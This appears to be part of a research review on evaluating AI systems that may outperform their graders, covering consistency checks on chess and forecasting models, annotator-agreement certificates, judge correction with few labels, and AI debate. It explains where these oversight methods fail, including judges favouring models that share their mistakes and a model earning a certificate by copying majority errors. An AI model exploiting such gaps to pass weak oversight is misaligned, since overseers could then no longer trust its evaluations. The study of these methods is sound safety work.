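The second and third ideas may be the most valuable, but the benchmark can't distinguish them from the fourth. For example, a plan from June 2023 for multiplying in fewer than n log n steps would not have matched OpenAI's paper, because the 30 months ended in December 2025, ten months before the paper came out.

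*Sci-Reasoning* (2026) uses a judge instead of a similarity threshold. A model receives the earlier papers that led to a prominent 2025 conference paper and proposes ten ideas. It succeeds if the judge decides that at least one matches the actual paper. *Sci-Reasoning* acknowledges that ideas without a match may still be valid, and calls the score a conservative estimate of what models can do. That description is fair for a model that mostly has the same ideas as researchers, but if a model has better ideas, its score could fall as it improves.

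Both designs are sensible tests of whether a model can predict where a field is heading, much as move matching is the right test for a chess program meant to play like a person.

Carrying out the ideas tests them more directly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes two studies by Si and colleagues. In the first, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, 5.64 against 4.84. In the second, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, and reviewers assessed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas scored significantly lower than the human ones, according to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026). The ideas date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that ratings of untested ideas can be misleading. The second study took the researchers over 4,000 hours.

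## Checking answers when no grader knows the right one

A forecast for 2035 has no answer key yet, and no program can verify it. A single move by a superhuman chess program raises the same problem. Win rates show how strong the program is overall, but not which of its moves were mistakes. Evaluators can still find some errors by comparing a system's answers with each other.

### Rules that related answers must obey

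If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40%, we know it has made a mistake before anyone has played a match. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

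Here f(x) is the system's answer to input x. P is a relation between the inputs, such as "one event requires the other", and Q is a relation that the correct answers must have when P holds. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

Their first test was on Leela, the self-taught chess program. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers compared its ratings of positions that should be equally good:

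| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

If two ratings should be equal but differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. Such inconsistencies are rare, but they can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

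Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Random sampling found a difference above 0.5 in 0.05% of rotated boards. A search algorithm that kept modifying the most inconsistent positions raised that share to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events that had not happened yet. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

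| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule applies to quantities such as the men's 100-meter world record, which can only get faster. The last row looks worse than it is because the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy for Bayes' rule, so a discrepancy of 0.04 counts as strong, compared with 0.2 for the first two rules.

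In the legal experiments, a small language model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on their criminal records. For 78 of them (5%), it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

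Some violations may be false alarms, since a reworded question can differ slightly in meaning. The researchers checked the rewordings by hand but say they may have missed some of these differences.

### Betting against incoherent forecasts

A bettor can profit from inconsistent probabilities without knowing anything about the events. Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election, and a forecaster gives each party a 60% chance. If the forecaster trusts these numbers, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given party wins. The bettor sells it one ticket for each party:

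| Winner | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Second party | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |

If the forecaster had given each party 40%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the size of this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Their imaginary bettor trades in a market where prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and move with each trade. Moving a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the example, the bettor does best by moving both prices to 50%. One event happens and the other doesn't, so the profit is

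ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

The profit is smaller than 20 cents because the price gets worse as the bettor trades. The researchers count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a bettor could earn from forecasts of 50% and 60% for the two parties.

This measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% total 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% total 90%, so both pairs are off by ten points. But the bettor's guaranteed profit is more than five times as large for the second pair.

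### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

To test whether these checks are related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions that had been resolved after the models' training data ended, 242 from prediction markets and 1,000 based on news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

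The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A high positive number means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
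| Rewording doesn't matter | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level MMLU questions, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Two of the checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. All ten checks combined predicted it only slightly better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a test unrelated to forecasting. Part of the correlation therefore probably exists because more capable models are better at both passing the checks and forecasting. The researchers point this out and add that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

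One of their examples helps explain why some checks are more informative than others. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording, although its answers carry no information. The formulas for the ten checks imply that it would pass seven. It fails the first one in the table because it would give 0.5 for "A and B", while the check requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the news questions, the three checks it fails were the three that correlated most strongly with accuracy.

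A system can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening, while another gives it 20% and 60%. The second forecaster's probabilities don't add up to 100%, so that forecaster would lose money to a bettor. But if the event doesn't happen, the second forecaster was much closer to the truth than the consistent one. In chess, a program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks on Leela. Language models trained on majority votes learned a similar shortcut, giving the same answer to every question.

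Making a forecaster more consistent also did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its forecasts with the consistent ones a bettor would choose. The program improved consistency on the rules it enforced, but not reliably on the others. In the election example, it would change both 60% forecasts to 50%. This correction is sure to improve the two forecasts taken together, since the bettor's profit is guaranteed. But the forecast for the winning party gets worse, dropping from 60% to 50%.

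Fluri and colleagues got similar results when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while strong violations of the rule about rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The increase is only five of 104 questions, so it could be chance, but there was no sign that improvement on one rule carried over to another.

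### Certifying a model from annotators' agreement

Consistency checks compare a system's answers with each other. Comparing people's answers in the same way can show, within limits, how accurate the people are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this comparison to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody has the true labels.

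The method first finds an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy. Two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂ always agree when both are right. If their successes are independent, this happens with probability a₁a₂. If they tend to succeed on the same questions, it happens more often. In either case

agreement ≥ a₁a₂

If both have the same accuracy a, then a can be at most the square root of their agreement. For K annotators, the general bound is

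average accuracy ≤ √( (1/K²) × sum of the agreement rates over all ordered pairs )

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1.

The second step finds a lower limit on the model's accuracy. The evaluators combine the annotators' labels, for instance by majority vote, and measure how often the model agrees with the combined label. The model's true accuracy is at least this agreement rate if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

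Suppose three annotators label a large test and each pair agrees on 81% of the questions. If they are equally accurate, they can be at most 90% accurate, since √0.81 = 0.9. The general bound is more cautious:

√( (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) / 9 ) ≈ 93.5%

If the assumptions hold, a model that agrees with the majority label on 95% of the questions would be at least 1.5 points more accurate than the average annotator.

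Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tests. In one, SNLI, five annotators had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The general bound put an upper limit of 90.4% on their accuracy, or 87.9% without the self-comparisons. The model SemBERT agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time, and the researchers calculated 99.99% confidence that it was better than the average annotator.

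That confidence is too high. It uses the 87.9% figure, which is guaranteed only if the annotators are equally accurate. With the general bound of 90.4%, the same formula gives roughly 70%. The formula also accounts only for random variation in which questions were on the test, not for the chance that one of the assumptions is false.

### How shared errors break the certificate

Shared errors can break the method in two ways. Take a two-choice test with 1,000 questions and three annotators. In the first case, the model has learned to copy the majority answer. All three annotators are right on 850 questions. On each of the other 150, two of them make the same mistake and the third is right. Each annotator is the one who is right on 50 of those 150, so each is right on 900 questions in total, but the majority is right on only 850.

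In the second case, all three annotators share a misconception and are wrong on the same 200 questions, while the model is perfect.

| | Copy of the majority | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' true accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Upper limit from their agreement | 96.6% | 100% |
| Model's agreement with the majority | 100% | 80% |
| Model's true accuracy | 85% | 100% |
| Certified as better than annotators? | Yes | No |

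The copy gets a certificate although it is five points worse than the average annotator. It violates the second assumption, because it repeats every mistake the majority makes. The perfect model satisfies both assumptions, but no model could get a certificate here, because the annotators always agree and so the upper limit on their accuracy is 100%. This method uses the majority label as a reference, so the perfect model loses credit wherever that label is wrong.

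The first failure is more worrying because language models usually train on labels from similar annotators and can learn their mistakes, as students in weak-to-strong training do. Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten annotators named the most common color or shape in a picture, and both assumptions held. But the image models in that test had trained on computer-generated examples, so they had little chance to pick up the annotators' habits.

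The researchers recommend collecting a small number of true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions for each new task. Collecting these labels is impossible for tasks that no person can do, and PGR in weak-to-strong training has the same limitation.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Sometimes evaluators can obtain only a few true labels, because each one takes an expert hours of work. A language model can judge the remaining outputs, and evaluators can use the true labels to correct its mistakes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how much expert work this saves.

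The paper first shows why a judge's scores need correcting. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 two-choice questions, and every model being tested is right on all of those and some others. The judge then ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy. A model with 850 right answers disagrees with the judge on 50 questions and scores 95%, a model with 950 right answers scores 85%, and a perfect model scores 80%.

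The correction is simple:

estimate = judge's average score + average of (true score − judge's score) on the checked answers

For example, a judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts then check a random sample of 200 other answers from the same model. The judge accepts 82% of these, and the experts accept 75%. The judge is too lenient by seven points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 73%. Evaluators have to repeat this for every model, because the judge's error can differ between models. For instance, judges are known to favor models that make mistakes similar to their own.

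The estimate is right on average, but it can be off because 200 answers are a small sample. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this kind of correction can at best halve the number of true labels needed. An estimate from 200 true labels and unlimited judge verdicts is therefore no more precise than one from 400 true labels alone.

The proof has two parts. The first uses a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, the Cramér–Rao bound. It shows that a judge can multiply the value of each true label by at most

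1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. The judge can account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true scores, and only true labels can settle the rest.

The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half. The argument is easiest to follow for a judge that gives each answer a probability r of being right, assuming that these probabilities are accurate. In the conference version (2025), the proof runs roughly as follows:

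1. Among answers that get probability r, the true score (1 or 0) still varies, with variance r(1 − r). Let V be the average of this over all answers. It is the variation that the judge cannot explain.
2. If the judge turned its probabilities into verdicts by accepting each answer with probability r, it would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). Its average error rate is therefore 2V.
3. Let b be the model's accuracy. The judge is no more accurate than the model, so 2V ≥ 1 − b.
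4. The total variance of the true scores is b(1 − b). The unexplained share is V divided by this, which is at least 1/(2b). Since b cannot exceed 1, that is at least one half.

For a model that is 90% accurate, the unexplained share is at least 1/1.8, so each true label is worth at most 1.8 labels. The savings can be much smaller. A judge that accepts every answer from this model is right 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because its verdicts don't show which answers are wrong.

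Tests on existing models agreed with the theory. On MMLU, the multiplier was below two, and often well below, when strong models judged each other. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

### When a judge can save more

The limit depends on how well the judge grades relative to how well the model answers. If grading is much easier than answering, a judge can grade more accurately than the model answers, even if the judge could not have produced the answers itself. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model can multiply the value of each label by up to four.

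The proof also assumes that evaluators choose the answers to check at random. They might do better by concentrating on the types of question where the judge is least reliable. Dorner and colleagues studied a related method that divides a test into groups and corrects the judge separately in each. When GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model, the multiplier stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. The proof does not cover methods that use question content to predict where the judge will be wrong, or estimates that accept a small bias to gain precision.

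Halving the number of labels needed is worthwhile when each one costs thousands of dollars, but it doesn't help with a task nobody can grade, because nobody can provide the remaining half.

### Giving the judge a critic

Another AI system might make the judge more accurate. In debate, an idea from 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. A judge who could not find a flaw alone might recognize it when the opponent points it out.

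*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate in which a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A copy of the model acts as a critic and decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only from the proposer, which is called consultancy.

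The researchers knew the correct verdicts because they used 976 programming problems with automatic tests and 120 visual puzzles with hidden solutions. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. They also examined how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution itself instead of summarizing what the others said:

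| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

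The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters most if the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. For grading alone, a single critique is therefore a shorter substitute for a debate.

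Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the last two rows of the table. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs of models are too few to establish it as a rule. An evaluator also needs known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge, so the first condition is hardest to check on the tasks where debate would be most useful.

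In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. A separate judge is useful mainly if the critic might be dishonest, and this experiment did not test that, because the critics were free to say what they thought.

### Debates in which one side must be wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned one side to argue for a false claim. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken belief about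 the general topic.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single copy of Claude argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after, and 53 is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

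Combining several people's answers worked better. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confidence was informative, as people who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. These are the results for models that judged without instructions to hold a particular belief:

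| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debate could also lead them to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. The accuracy of Gemma, the smallest model in the table, fell from nearly three-quarters to chance level.

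Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. They told some judges to believe the truth about the topic and others to believe something false. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. When the seven judges were a mix of models from different companies, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also told the judges in the mixed groups to play people of different backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.
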